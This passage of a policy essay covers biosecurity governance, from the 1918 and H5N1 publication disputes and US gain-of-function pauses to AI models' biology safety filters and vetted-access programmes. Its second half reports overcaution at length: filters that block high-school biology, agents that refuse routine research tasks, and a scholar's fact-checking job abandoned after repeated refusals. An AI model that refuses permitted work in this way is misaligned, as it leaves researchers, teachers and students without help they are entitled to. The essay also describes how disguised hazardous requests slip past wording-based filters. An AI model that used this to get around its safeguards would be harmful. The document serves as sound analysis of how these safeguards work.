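NIH is only now replacing those guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work.

The scientists at Asilomar addressed the risk of accidental escape and left deliberate misuse aside. The Biological Weapons Convention, in which governments promised not to build biological weapons, took effect a month later, on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Neither arrangement addressed the risk that a would-be attacker could learn from published papers.

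### The 1918 influenza papers

That problem became urgent in October 2005, when two papers appeared on the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. *Nature* published the last part of the virus's genetic sequence, and *Science* published an account of how government scientists had reconstructed the live virus and tested it in animals.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel of outside experts advising the American government, reviewed the work shortly before publication and unanimously supported releasing it. Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, two well-known technologists, called the decision extremely foolish in *The New York Times* and described the genome as "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". Philip Sharp, a Nobel prize-winning biologist, argued in *Science* that publication was right for public health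 and national security, because other researchers needed the information to develop defences.

The US government did not restrict the papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, but it did restrict access to the virus. It added the strain to the list of dangerous agents that people may handle only after an FBI records check. This burdened only a small number of laboratories.

Research on the 1918 influenza virus produced some of the promised benefits. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, older people were less likely than usual to fall ill, and comparisons with the 1918 virus helped to explain why. The two viruses share features that people born early in the twentieth century had already been exposed to. In 2010 researchers reported that the 2009 vaccine protected mice against the 1918 strain. This protection also makes the 1918 virus a less attractive weapon, since many people now have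 some immunity to its relatives.

There is no known case of anyone misusing the papers in the 21 years since, but this is weaker evidence of their safety than it sounds. If Righetti's baseline estimate of a 0.15% annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic is roughly right, the chance of getting through 21 years without one is about 97%, regardless of what *Science* and *Nature* published. Making DNA has also become far cheaper since 2005. A government could still restrict the virus further, but it could not withdraw the published sequence from circulation.

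### The H5N1 dispute

By the end of 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could become able to spread easily between people. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research.

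Fouchier told a reporter from *Science* that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Paul Keim, an anthrax specialist who chaired the biosecurity board, told the same reporter, "I don't think anthrax is scary at all compared to this." In December 2011 the board advised both teams to publish their general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work, the first time it had given such advice.

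Kawaoka replied in *Nature* that natural H5N1 was already a threat and might acquire the same ability by itself. He thought it would be "irresponsible not to study the underlying mechanisms". Three senior NIH officials, including its director Francis Collins, defended the research in *The Washington Post* under the headline "A flu virus risk worth taking". They expected it to show people monitoring bird flu which mutations to look for and to let manufacturers start on vaccines before a pandemic strain appeared.

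Critics feared that a terrorist could copy the viruses or that a virus could escape from a laboratory. They also doubted the benefits, because countries with the most bird flu often took months to sequence samples, which is too slow for an early warning, and the same mutation can behave differently in another strain.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza researchers agreed to stop this type of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. According to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, its purpose was to give the community time to discuss the work. New American rules on such research followed in February 2013.

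The attempt to withhold the details failed much sooner. Health officials in countries with bird flu would have needed the full papers, but the American government had no system for deciding who should get them. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference in Malta. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and heard that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. It then supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out within three months. The dispute had delayed them by roughly half a year and made them far more famous.

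The two papers have brought modest benefits. Some scientists cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) argue that knowing the mutations helps experts judge how much attention a new bird virus deserves in pandemic planning. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cows in 2024, researchers checked its genome for changes that laboratory studies had linked to infection of mammals. That is useful, but supporters have been unable to point to a licensed vaccine or drug that depended on the papers. Critics add that safer methods such as computer modelling might have taught scientists as much.

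The two sides disagreed much more about the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated that one laboratory doing such work for one year had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of accidentally causing a pandemic, which they converted into 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. Fouchier replied that, given the precautions in his own laboratory, such an accident should happen less than once in 33 billion years.

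Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure for a single laboratory, 0.1% a year, is not far below Righetti's baseline of 0.15% for all lone attackers in the world. If the true risk is near the top of their range, accidents are the main reason to limit these experiments. That reason does not apply to restrictions on chatbots or textbooks, because reading an explanation does not expose anyone to a virus.

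### The funding pause and the review panel

Accidents also prompted the next restriction. In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research. In October the White House nevertheless stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible, and asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily.

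NIH sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions. The Congressional Research Service later could not determine with certainty which projects had stopped. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that the pause had initially affected 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were trying to develop mice that could catch the disease, so that they could test treatments. MERS was killing people in Saudi Arabia at the time. The exemptions limited the damage, but they also show that the pause's original wording covered work that almost nobody wanted to stop.

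During the 38-month pause, the government commissioned a long risk assessment, and in 2016 its biosecurity board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight. This work improved understanding of the risks, though it did not obviously require a three-year halt.

Under the system that replaced the pause in December 2017, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens before the department funded them. The White House had told every relevant agency to set up such a process, but according to the Congressional Research Service, only this department did. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, and in 2018 it approved further work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. The public found out when *Science* reported the approval the following year.

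A restriction this narrow hardly burdens research, but it may also achieve very little. Its weakest point was that NIH had to decide which of its own grants to send for review. The best-known example is an NIH-funded experiment on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the review system covered it. Some outside experts disagreed. Others argued that the work had not enhanced the viruses, since both the original and the modified versions could infect human cells.

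Nobody has shown that this experiment was connected to COVID-19, and the origin of the pandemic remains in dispute. But the pandemic made the definition of gain of function a political issue.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Both sides of the debate were fairly satisfied. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and complained mainly that the public would learn too little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who has warned against impeding useful virus research,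 also welcomed the policy, but said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the rules. Researchers did not know whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some researchers welcomed the order, while several experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits.

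Officials released the replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July, and it had not appeared when the Congressional Research Service checked in mid-July. The new DNA screening policy that the same order had demanded followed on 5 November. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it was 15 months late.

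Under the July policy, federal agencies may no longer fund some research that was previously subject to review. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, making it resistant to vaccines or treatments, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban on recreating extinct agents would probably have ruled out the 1918 reconstruction.

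Research that only might lead to such an outcome goes to a single independent board, which should normally answer within 90 days. Scientists have to certify in writing which category their work belongs to. If they get it wrong, they and their institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or apply to laboratories that take no federal money. It covers purely computational work only if a country or organisation "of concern" is involved.

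In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director says the first explicit ban on such research will protect American lives. Review by an independent board is also clearly better than having a funder check its own grants. But the ban's boundary is unclear. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, called the difference between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research ambiguous. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

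Adapting a human virus to mice changes which hosts it infects, so the MERS researchers of 2014 would again have had to argue that their work was not dangerous. Because a wrong answer carries a five-year penalty, many scientists would sensibly choose another topic. Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to have this effect. Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade, said the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

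The first results support the worry that the restrictions are too broad. Forty projects that NIH paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. It is also one of the world's deadliest infections, so research delays could easily cause more deaths than they prevent.

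NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps these projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance under one section of the policy, and until January under another. In late November, Harvard Medical School still classed the policy as a future change in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes, and told institutions to keep watching for guidance.

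### How the temporary limits ended

All four halts were meant to be temporary, and their planned endings differed a lot.

| Halt | Planned end | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A conference early the next year | 7 months |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | After 60 days | 12 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | When the government adopted a new policy | 38 months |
| "Dangerous" gain-of-function funding, 2025 | When a replacement policy appeared, due in 120 days | Over 18 months, still in force in late November 2026 |

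The two voluntary halts were shorter, and scientists seem to have respected both, even after the 60 days had run out. Four cases are too few to prove that a defined end was the reason. The fields were small, most of the leading researchers knew each other, and those who stopped work also had a say in when to restart. Organising a similar halt among the thousands of laboratories that can now do this work would be much harder.

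Grant holders also obeyed the government's halts because they had no choice, but the halts tended to drag on. Officials faced almost no consequences for missing a deadline, while a doctoral student whose project stopped in 2014 could have lost most of a degree. The 2025 order set a deadline for writing the new policy but not for ending the suspension, which continued after the deadline passed. An expiry date on the suspension would have given officials a reason to finish the policy on time.

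These halts restrained only people who were willing to comply. They were a sensible way to reduce accidents but a poor way to prevent terrorism, because none of them would have stopped someone who intended harm and had their own laboratory and money.

### Screening papers before publication

In 2011 the biosecurity board had months to consider two manuscripts, but many biologists now post their papers on bioRxiv, a public website, before any journal has reviewed them. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much dual-use material appears there.

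Researchers collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, relevant techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score the 1,000 most recent of these three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 signs of dual-use concern. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any sign.

The often-quoted 52,000 is therefore the number of preprints searched by keyword. If the older keyword matches were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550 papers, or 1% of the preprints. That is still about five a week on one website, far too many to scrutinize as the H5N1 papers were.

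A flag does not mean much by itself, though. Random biology preprints without the keywords scored close to zero, so the method can identify papers on the subject, but it is less clear that it can identify dangerous ones. The instructions to the model include an example study comparing how naturally occurring H5N1 strains spread in hamsters, and the example answer counts it as moderate evidence of "enhancement". No experts checked the results on a large scale. A second model gave the same type of papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's repeated scores did not reach the usual standard of reliability on any of the 17 signs, and the names of several signs differ between tables.

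Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous or that anyone should have suppressed them. They suggest that authors could declare dual-use content when they submit a paper, and that the same kind of screening could help developers decide what to leave out of a model's training data. A more ambitious proposal is for journals to publish abstracts openly and give detailed methods only to researchers who have proved their identity, as some genetic databases already do with patients' data.

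This is close to what the American government wanted for the H5N1 papers and could not arrange in time. A permanent system would have a better chance of working than one improvised during a scandal. It would have to reach authors before they posted anything, because deleting a preprint does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

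## Filters on public models and what they cost legitimate users

A chatbot company has a second or two to decide about each question, usually without knowing who is asking, whereas a journal can spend weeks on a paper that a screening tool has flagged.

### How a developer blocks a request

When the student asks a model such as Fable 5 why some respiratory viruses spread easily between people, her question has to pass several controls before the model answers.

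Developers build one control into the model itself by training it to decline harmful requests, so it may process a user's whole question and then reply that it can't help.

The other controls are safety classifiers, which run outside the model. To build one, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and allow. It then prepares training examples based on those rules and trains the classifier on them.

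According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check uploaded files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations as well as the question. The student could ask something harmless and still trigger a block because of a paper she attached. A classifier can also cut off an answer the model has already started.

If a classifier flags a user's request, Anthropic's apps normally rerun it on Opus 5, a less capable model, and tell the user about the switch. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may refuse too. Other products show a refusal. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 also get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

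Anthropic deliberately blocks some content it considers very likely harmless. Because of this safety margin, a small error near the boundary should block a harmless request rather than let a dangerous one through. Most of the dispute over Fable 5 has been about how wide the margin should be.

### Why most flagged requests are innocent

When a harm is very rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people, which is also why British vetting turns away mostly harmless students. Suppose a chatbot receives a million biology requests, ten of them from people planning an attack. A filter that wrongly flags even a small share of the other requests will flag far more innocent people than attackers. The figure of ten is made up, since nobody knows the real number.

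Suppose also that the filter catches 96.4% of harmful requests, the best result among the 52 models tested in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6, which achieved that result, also refused 23.7% of the harmless prompts. The table shows the outcomes at that rate of wrongful refusals and at two much lower ones.

| Innocent requests flagged by mistake | Number of innocent requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
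|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 237,000 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,040 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 105 |

The first row overstates the problem for everyday use, because many of the harmless prompts in BioTIER were deliberately close to dangerous subjects. But even if a filter wrongly flagged only one innocent request in a thousand, about 99% of the requests it flagged would be innocent. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about ten innocent requests in a million.

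The filter in this example still stops nearly all of the harmful requests, but a flag is very weak evidence that the sender is an attacker. A company that closed every flagged account would punish hundreds or thousands of innocent people for each attacker. Passing their questions to a slightly weaker model would do them much less harm.

A second, slower check can also help. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 innocent requests in the middle row and none of the harmful ones, about one in 11 of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

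### The Fable 5 episode

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched the model on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of the same class predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

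Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It admitted that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", but reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes programmers and accountants, so it gives little indication of how often the safeguards triggered for biologists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

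In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The model's safety filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology. The biology questions included one on natural selection in giraffes and one on the electron transport chain, which helps mitochondria supply cells with energy. The filter blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

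The filter blocked 11 of the 15 virology questions, four fewer than in high-school biology. With only 15 questions in each subject, that difference could easily be chance, though the tester concluded that the filter was harsher on introductory material than on virology, its presumed target. The results show more reliably that the filter treated the two subjects similarly, as one would expect if Anthropic had blocked nearly all of biology.

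Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for all users later in June, while the model was under US government restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Biologists still faced the same filter when access resumed.

In August Anthropic replaced the filter with one that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The change was supposed to be most noticeable to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or biology coursework, and to give doctors and nurses more help with clinical questions.

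The 85% figure is the drop in the number of fallbacks, not an error rate. If Fable 5 had previously switched models 1,000 times a day over biology, it would now do so 150 times. Anthropic has not said how many of those 150 would be mistakes, or how many dangerous requests the new filter misses compared with the old one. It has said only that the filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

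Professional biologists gained much less. In September LatchBio, a biology software company, ran its tests on the next version, Fable 5.1. The model answered seven of the 100 drug-development tasks in one set. It almost always refused work on pathogens, including antimicrobial resistance, and refused some analyses of how human genetic variants affect responses to drugs. It never refused tasks on zebrafish, mice and other standard laboratory animals, and it helped with general statistical methods.

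Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the current version still sends many biology queries to less capable models. The company's help page lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the affected subjects, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. The filter now obstructs school pupils much less than it did at launch, but drug designers still have to use a weaker model unless they get adjusted safeguards through a verification programme for life scientists.

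### Which requests the filters catch

Fable 5's first filter was extreme, so it isn't a good guide to filters in general. Researchers have since tested many models on both harmless and dangerous requests.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks and 46 hazardous ones. The routine tasks came from published research and often contained words such as "toxin" or "pathogen". One asked for small proteins that would attach to a cobra toxin, which is similar to work on antivenoms. The hazardous tasks were fictional and sounded ordinary, and an agent could recognise the danger only by analysing the attached data. The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it use files and tools.

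The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine work and between 1% and 62% of the hazards. Nearly all refused routine work more often than hazards. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which act before the model can analyse the task. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined 4%.

This result is partly due to the study's design. Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and kept such words out of the hazardous ones, so any filter that relied on wording would do badly. They also found that configurations that refused more routine tasks refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), and took this as a sign that wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation could also mean that some companies are stricter about biology in general.

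The study is better evidence that strict models can still miss hazards. Claude Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds, yet every configuration missed at least 38% of the hazards. Asking agents to judge the risk of the tasks instead of performing them helped only a little. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% when they performed the tasks. That comparison is uncertain because the filters blocked so many runs that few were left to analyse.

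BioTIER, which SecureBio developed, gives a more favourable picture of how models treat harmless questions. It has 542 prompts, written by 15 experts with doctorates:

- 249 prompts concern the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks no public model should help with.
- 149 prompts concern dual-use research, which it would open only to verified scientists.
- 144 prompts are harmless, and every model should answer them.

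The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts in the first two groups, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the dangerous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share of any model. The harmless questions it refused were mostly about risky subjects rather than general biology.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal a minority problem. That is fair by number of models, but the few that over-refused were mostly Anthropic's more capable models, which many scientists want to use. The strictest models also had a large gap in one topic, which SecureBio sensibly does not name. That topic accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous prompts that the top four wrongly answered.

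The two benchmarks appear to disagree about over-refusal mainly because they define it differently. BioSecBench-Refusal can class virus engineering methods as routine work if they come from published research. BioTIER classes them as dual-use, so a public model gets credit for refusing to explain them. A change that improves a company's score on one benchmark could therefore worsen its score on the other. Neither definition is simply wrong, because a scientist at work needs different access from an anonymous member of the public.

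*RefusalBench* has the same difficulty. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that were nearly identical except for the target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, or one with clear dual-use potential. Refusal rates across the 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate on the ordinary proteins from its rate on the dual-use ones, so a model that refused everything would score zero.

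Grok 4.20 scored best, at 0.787 out of 1, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more requests than earlier versions but was no better at detecting dual-use ones on this test, and it scored 65% lower. But some of the "dual-use" requests asked for proteins that attach to a bacterial toxin, much like the cobra task that Wintermute's group counted as legitimate. The score measures how well a model separates the categories, and people can disagree about which categories it should refuse.

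Refusal rates also depend on when and how somebody tests a model. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models a few weeks later. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Refusals of harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points for any of the four. Gemini's rise came after Google had apparently added an external filter. Its result is the best evidence that a company can tighten a filter without blocking many more ordinary biology requests, though it comes from one model and one set of 144 prompts.

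The results for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 were much less consistent. It refused about 95% of all the requests in RefusalBench, including harmless ones, but fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. Such a large gap is probably due in part to how the testers accessed the model or scored its answers. A buyer who relied on one published refusal rate could be badly misled.

### Students, teachers and a biosecurity scholar

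Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), he describes giving a team of Claude agents the manuscript of his review of research on AI and biosecurity, along with his library of sources, and asking them to verify every statistic. This worked well until the subject matter triggered refusals. He tried other models, but nearly all of them refused at some point, so he gave up and reread everything himself.

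The refusals slowed Turner's work and may have left errors in a paper meant to help people assess biological risk. It is hard to see what they prevented, since he had already written the manuscript and collected the sources.

Many less prominent researchers have similar complaints. An academic in Brazil started a discussion titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* on OpenAI's user forum after the company's coding agent, Codex, stopped during an overnight research task. The academic uses OpenAI's tools for genomics, teaching and scientific writing, and had reported much the same problem a year earlier.

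A virologist in Taiwan said that ChatGPT would not tell them whether cells become more or less acidic during an enterovirus infection. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States could not use it for about half of their work. Another user could not get it to check the spelling in a finished manuscript.

OpenAI's warning invited researchers to apply for trusted access, but several people in the discussion had personal accounts and no institution that could apply for them. The virologist said the refusals were forcing a move to other AI services, some of which may have weaker safeguards. If many researchers do this, OpenAI loses legitimate users without its filter becoming any harder for attackers to avoid.

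People who get a good answer rarely start a forum discussion, so we cannot use these complaints to estimate how common the problem is. Readers also cannot confirm who wrote them. The complaints do show the kinds of work that filters interrupt, and they are consistent with the benchmark results. The virologist suspected that the words "virus" and "replication" had caused the block, which is the type of mistake BioSecBench-Refusal was designed to reveal.

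Refusals can also make an assistant too unreliable to plan work around, even if most requests succeed. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who helped to write BioSecBench-Refusal, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering "is one of frustration". Both he and LatchBio have a professional interest in looser filters, but a company without that interest would have less reason to run thousands of biology tasks to find out which ones the filters allow.

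Teachers probably lost the most when Fable 5 launched, as its filter blocked basic lessons along with everything else. In Anthropic's own apps, they could still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which answered all 120 of the anonymous tester's questions. But a tutoring program built on Fable 5 would have shown an error unless its makers had set up a fallback. The August revision should have fixed much of this, although nobody seems to have published a repeat of the exam test.

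### The developers' reply

Anthropic argues that a fallback is far better than an outright refusal. This is convincing for short questions, since a pupil who asks about giraffes loses almost nothing when Opus answers, but less so for long research tasks. LatchBio found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals outside its biosecurity tests came after the model had begun the analysis, typically after four commands. A scientist then has to restart the work or continue with a model that makes more statistical mistakes. In LatchBio's examples, Opus 5 overcounted genetic deletions and treated repeated samples from the same people as independent, while Fable 5.1 avoided both errors.

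The company also defends broad filters by arguing that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look ordinary. BioSecBench-Refusal supports this, because concealed hazards often got through. But a longer list of alarming words would not have caught them. A filter can reliably stop well-disguised requests by blocking nearly all of biology, as Fable 5's first one did, or by getting much better at analysing what a request would produce. The August revision may therefore have let more disguised requests through, and outsiders can't tell how many without published figures.

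Developers can also point out that preventing an epidemic is worth a little wasted time. In the earlier break-even example, the benefit of strong model safeguards and DNA screening was about $7.4 billion a year. If a wrongful block wastes half an hour of a researcher's time, worth $30, it would take about 250 million wrongful blocks a year to cancel out that benefit. If the danger had only a one-in-five chance of being real, it would still take about 50 million. The half-hour and the $30 are guesses, and one company's filter would provide only part of the benefit, but lost time alone is unlikely to make a filter disproportionate.

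Filters on public models could delay new medicines. Anthropic says that its protein designers completed parts of the drug design process about ten times faster with Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. Patients would not get new drugs ten times sooner, because clinical trials take up much of the time needed to develop a drug. But if the claim is even roughly right, keeping the model from most drug designers harms people's health, which is far worse than sending a pupil's question to Opus. The case for the remaining restrictions therefore depends on how quickly legitimate drug developers can get through verification.

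### Reducing the cost of a wrongful block

A company can make its filter less burdensome without weakening it, most easily by telling users when the filter has acted. Anthropic's apps show a notice when they switch from Fable to Opus and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses and they can decide what to do.

At launch, however, Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with some AI development work without telling the user, as Willison (2026) noted. It now lists AI development among the subjects where users should see the switch. A hidden limit in biology would be worse than a refusal, because a scientist could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best answer.

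A notice also has to reach the person who reads the result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches between models in a separate log and not in the answer, so professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. A notice would be more useful if it also showed whether the question or an attached file had caused the block. The student could then remove the file and ask again. The notice should not name the exact phrase, because that would help people with bad intentions reword their requests.

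Appeals are a bigger gap. Anthropic invites users to report wrongful blocks and says the reports help narrow the filter, but it does not promise on its help page to reconsider the blocked request. People in the OpenAI discussion complained that they could not reach a human. Staff could not review every flag by hand, but few users would bother to appeal. If 2% of the 10,000 wrongly flagged requests in the earlier example led to an appeal, staff would have 200 cases to review for every million biology requests. An attacker could appeal too, but would have to explain the project to a person and leave a record.

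Companies should bear more of the cost when their filters block harmless requests. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has produced anything, while blocks in some other subjects are free. It says the charge discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the areas where its false-positive rates are lowest. But a researcher whose harmless request is blocked still pays for it. Refunding the charge after a successful appeal would fix this without helping attackers much.

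Anthropic evidently measures its false-positive rates, since it compares them across subjects, but its help page does not give them. A useful report would give the share of dangerous requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked in each field, including high-school biology, clinical medicine and drug design. Each figure would need a date, because filters change within weeks. Companies could safely publish detailed figures for blocked harmless requests, but they should publish only an overall figure for missed dangerous ones, since attackers could use a breakdown by topic to find where a filter fails.

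Companies would still choose the test questions themselves, so outside checks are necessary too. SecureBio now runs a public tracker that shows how often models refuse its dangerous prompts and answer its harmless ones. It shares the prompts only with AI developers and approved researchers, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from them. Developers with access could still train their models to do well on the test, so SecureBio has withheld some prompts to detect this.

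## Vetted access for scientists

The researchers whom public filters obstruct most are often the easiest to identify. A virologist usually has an employer, a publication record and a committee that reviews the safety of her experiments. A company can check these and give her access to capabilities that it withholds from anonymous users. Such trusted access could spare her most wrongful blocks, but it makes each decision more consequential, because someone who fails the check loses a whole tool instead of one answer.

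### How an organisation gets access

A vaccine company that wants to use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life-science research, must apply under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. An employee with authority to represent the company submits the application, completes a check of the organisation and describes the planned research. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator of the company's account accepts the terms and authorises activation. The company then chooses which of its scientists may use the models. The scientists may use them only for internal work and can't offer them to outsiders through a product.

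OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives three conditions for approval. The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and keep the model in a secure environment that only approved users can enter.

OpenAI has a separate scheme for biologists who want to use its ordinary models. An organisation that fills in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has to prove the applicant's identity and affiliation and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. The terms also cover misuse by the organisation's own staff, with references to channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI adds biosafety and security controls to these checks and acknowledges that the standard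 safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Scientists give up some privacy in return for vetted access. Anthropic offers vetted organisations Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions on biology. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A drug company might object, since its questions could reveal an unpublished compound. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems.

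Companies can withdraw access quickly. OpenAI's biology customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend or end their access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

### Who can apply now

These were the main options at the start of December 2026:

| Programme | What it opens | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Ordinary models, for approved biology work | Organisations |
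| OpenAI's Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5, for everyday research | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind, but not for use in a laboratory's own software | Laboratories at US universities |
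| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.2 | Life-science researchers |

Research users get the stronger models, but OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, presumably because Research organisations have passed a more demanding review.

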